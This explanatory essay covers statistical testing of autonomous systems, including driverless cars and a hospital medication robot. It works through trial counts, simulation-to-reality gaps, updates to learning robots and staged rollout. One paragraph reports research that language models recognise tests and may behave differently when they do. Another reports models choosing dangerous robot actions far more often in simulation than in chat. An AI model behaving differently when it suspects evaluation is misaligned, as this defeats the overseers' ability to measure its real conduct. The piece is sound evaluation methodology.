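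The trials must also differ from each other. A thousand simulated copies of the robot doing the same round amount to little more than one trial. If 30,000 rounds come in groups of ten nearly identical rounds, and the robot passes or fails each group as a whole, the tester has only 3,000 independent trials and can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that driverless cars need more testing after failures, and still more when the failures are consecutive.

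### Why nobody could test cars for deaths before release

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

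Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take even longer, because researchers would have to see (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

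*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates by RAND and two companies rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, because Kalra and Paddock calculated it with the binomial distribution. It hardly affects the figure of 8.8 billion miles either, since 96 deaths is not a small number.

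Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. By late 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week, a pace that would reach 275 million in under three years. But the fleet drives those miles after release, with passengers, and Waymo changes the software along the way.

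### Situations that the test site leaves out

Suppose a mock ward includes 99% of the situations that the robot will meet in use. The robot breaks the rule 1 time in 10,000 there, but 5% of the time in everything else, such as a power cut or a physician with laryngitis. Its rate on the real ward is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000, six times the tested figure. Running more trials on the same mock ward would not help. Even a robot that never failed there would break the rule 5 times in 10,000 on the real ward. To get below 1 in 10,000, the missing situations would have to make up less than 0.2% of the robot's work.

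Testers can use supervised rounds to estimate how often a new kind of situation will come up. They sort the situations into kinds and count how many kinds have come up exactly once. If 20 kinds have come up exactly once in 2,000 rounds, roughly 20/2,000 = 1% of future rounds will bring a new kind of situation. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. It depends on how finely the testers sort the situations, and it does not measure how badly the robot will behave in a new one.

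Once testers know about a rare situation, they can stage it. If glare affects 1% of rounds, the robot has to do about 60,000 ordinary rounds to encounter it 600 times, but on a mock ward someone can switch on a lamp 600 times. If the robot never breaks the rule in those 600 trials, its violation rate under glare is probably below 0.5%, so glare adds at most half a violation per 10,000 rounds. This is the best argument for testing in a controlled environment over watching the robot at work, provided that the lamp resembles real glare.

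### How well simulation predicts the real robot

Simulation is the cheapest way to collect 30,000 trials. To see whether the results carry over, Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, had five controllers arrange objects on a table, using the same 45 layouts in simulation and with a real low-cost arm:

| Controller | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
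| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The simulation ranked all five controllers correctly but overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place. Because the error varies so much between controllers, a tester cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

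Other studies find similar errors, though not always in the same direction. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation picked the better of two controllers in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. *X2Real* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, but in one task, involving glasses and a wooden shelf, the robot succeeded in 70% of real attempts and none of the simulated ones.

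These figures measure success at a task, and rule-breaking may be harder to predict. Peng and colleagues compared three controllers in four matched settings. They ran each controller 30 times per setting in simulation and another 30 times on a real arm. Across the twelve combinations of controller and setting, simulated and real success rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were almost unrelated (r = 0.09). The same kinds of violation occurred in both, though. For example, one controller knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

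Peng and colleagues call this an initial study, and chance may explain part of the weak correlation. If a robot breaks a rule in 6 of 30 runs, its true rate could be from about 8% to 39%. The real scenes also only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person judged violations in the real scenes, while software judged them in the simulation. Still, until someone gets a better result, a hospital should use simulation to find out how a robot breaks rules, not how often.

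Testers can combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between the simulated and real outcomes of the same situation. At best, n real trials become as informative as n/(1 − r²) real trials without simulation, so 100 real trials are equivalent to about 526 when r = 0.9 but only about 101 when r = 0.1. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes one such method, SureSim, and reports that simulated runs added no precision when the correlation was low.

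Written questions can be an even worse substitute for real trials. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six AI models harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as putting away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. For one model, the rate rose from 2% to 80%. The increase came entirely from the three models whose developers publish their weights. Written tests are therefore less reliable for some models than for others, and a tester cannot tell from the written answers alone which models those are.

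According to research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), language models can often recognise a test and may then behave differently, frequently more safely. Nobody appears to have shown this for a physical robot. In early versions of Alt's benchmark, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, though that alone does not show that they acted differently. To reduce this suspicion, Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one, and a hospital could do the same.

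### When the robot goes on learning

The rule of three assumes that every trial involves the same robot. If a robot faces 50 occasions a day and updates its policy every night, each version gets only 50 trials, which can show at best that the rate is below 3/50, or 6%.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation makes the same assumption. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the calculation requires both the car and the way people use it to stay the same. He still agrees with them that accident-free driving takes a long time to prove anything when it is the only evidence.

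An assessor usually has other evidence, including tests of earlier versions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to use it cautiously. Suppose that before the trial she has confidence θ that the robot's violation rate is no higher than ε, a target well below the limit p. Cautiously, she assumes that a robot that misses the target has a rate just above p, because an unacceptable robot of that kind is the hardest to catch. After n clean trials, the odds that the robot is acceptable are

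θe^(−εn) : (1 − θ)e^(−pn)

For 95% confidence the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

trials. In the example that Zhao and colleagues give, p is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million. With the same ratio and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the ward robot would need about 7,500 or 52,000 clean trials.

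Prior confidence can therefore cut the testing needed by three quarters, so the assessor has to justify that confidence with evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation and on verifying a simple safety system that does not learn, such as one that stops the car.

They also calculate what happens when a new version replaces one that has already driven the 69 million miles:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
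|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met a very strict target and has a weaker belief about the new one. Small doubts about an update add many miles, but Waymo's school-bus fault shows that such doubts can be justified.

A maker can reduce the doubt by limiting how much an update changes. Suppose it replays 30,000 randomly chosen past rounds through the new version, and the new version makes the same choices as the tested one in all of them. By the rule of three, the two versions differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000 rounds. If the tested version broke the rule on fewer than 1 in 10,000, the new one does so on fewer than 2 in 10,000. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90%.)

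The maker should compare each new version with the one that passed the test, not with the previous night's, because a hundred nightly updates that each change 1 round in 10,000 could together change 1 in 100. The comparison works only for small updates. A robot that has learned something useful will often choose differently from the tested version, and testers then have to repeat the relevant trials.

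A fixed safety system also helps. Zhao and colleagues think that if a simple one catches most errors, assessors can treat the failure rate as roughly constant while the learned part changes, but they add that further learning changes which errors the system has to catch. Testers can look for such changes with the design used in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which AI agents in a simulated household gain experience from 269 harmless tasks before researchers give them 269 hazardous ones. A hospital could let a copy of its robot learn from a month of quiet rounds, then repeat the tests with the screaming actor and the slow physician.

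### Continuing the test after release

RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with simulators, staged scenarios and pilot studies, GlobalSpec reports. They also wanted regulations that could change with the technology. Under both proposals, testing would continue after release.

The rule of three can guide how fast a release grows. After n occasions without a violation, the violation rate is probably below 3/n, so the next n occasions should bring fewer than three violations on average. If the hospitals double the total number of occasions at each stage, they should expect no more than about three violations per stage.

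For example, one ward produces 3,000 occasions in 60 days. The hospitals continue on that ward for another 60 days, then double the number of wards every 60 days. In under two years they reach 512 wards and a total of about three million occasions. If the robots never break the rule on any of them, that is enough to show that they break it less than once in a million occasions. One ward alone would need more than 160 years to show this. The calculation assumes that the new wards resemble the old ones and that the software stays the same. It also covers only the average rate, so a fault shared by every copy could still affect all 512 wards on the same night.

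Monitoring has to continue throughout, and its value depends on the share of violations it detects. If the cupboard log catches a share d, n occasions without a recorded violation show only that the violation rate is below 3/(dn). If the log misses half, the hospital needs twice as many occasions to establish the same limit. Monitoring is also slow. If an update makes the robot skip one check in 100, a single ward needs six days to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one skipped check, and by then the robot will have skipped three on average.

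Three skipped checks may be tolerable, but three fatal doses are not. For the gravest rules, testers should examine each safeguard separately. Suppose a dispenser refuses any dose above the maximum. A patient gets an overdose only if the robot requests one and the dispenser releases it:

Pr(overdose) = Pr(robot requests it) × Pr(dispenser releases it, given that request)

If 3,000 trials without a failure show that each of the two probabilities is below 1 in 1,000, their product is below one in a million. Testing both takes 6,000 trials instead of three million, and testers can use sugar pills in all of them.

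Testing the dispenser separately reduces the number of trials needed only if the testers use the mistakes the robot would actually make. If they request ten tablets at once 3,000 times, but the robot's typical mistake is to request the right dose twice within an hour, they haven't measured how often the dispenser catches that mistake. At worst, it misses every repeated dose, and the trials show only that the overall failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

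### What a pass allows a hospital to claim

If the robot makes all 3,000 required checks in a trial, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that this version skips fewer than 1 check in 1,000 on wards like the one in the trial. It would need further evidence to make the same claim about a children's ward, or about a version that has learned for another month. No number of trials could prove that the robot will never skip a check.

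The protocol's pass mark for grave rules, "no breaches", is much less strict than it sounds. If the robot makes 5,000 deliveries during the trial and never gives a patient someone else's medicine, the hospital has shown only that such mistakes happen on fewer than 6 in 10,000 deliveries. At 100,000 deliveries a year, there could still be 60 of them. Approval for that task must therefore depend on a separate safeguard, such as a scanner that checks the patient's wristband.

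The same trial can provide much stronger evidence for rejecting a robot than for approving one. If the limit is one grave breach in a million deliveries, a robot that meets it has at most a 0.5% chance of committing a grave breach during 5,000 deliveries. A single grave breach in the trial would be strong evidence that the robot does not meet the limit.
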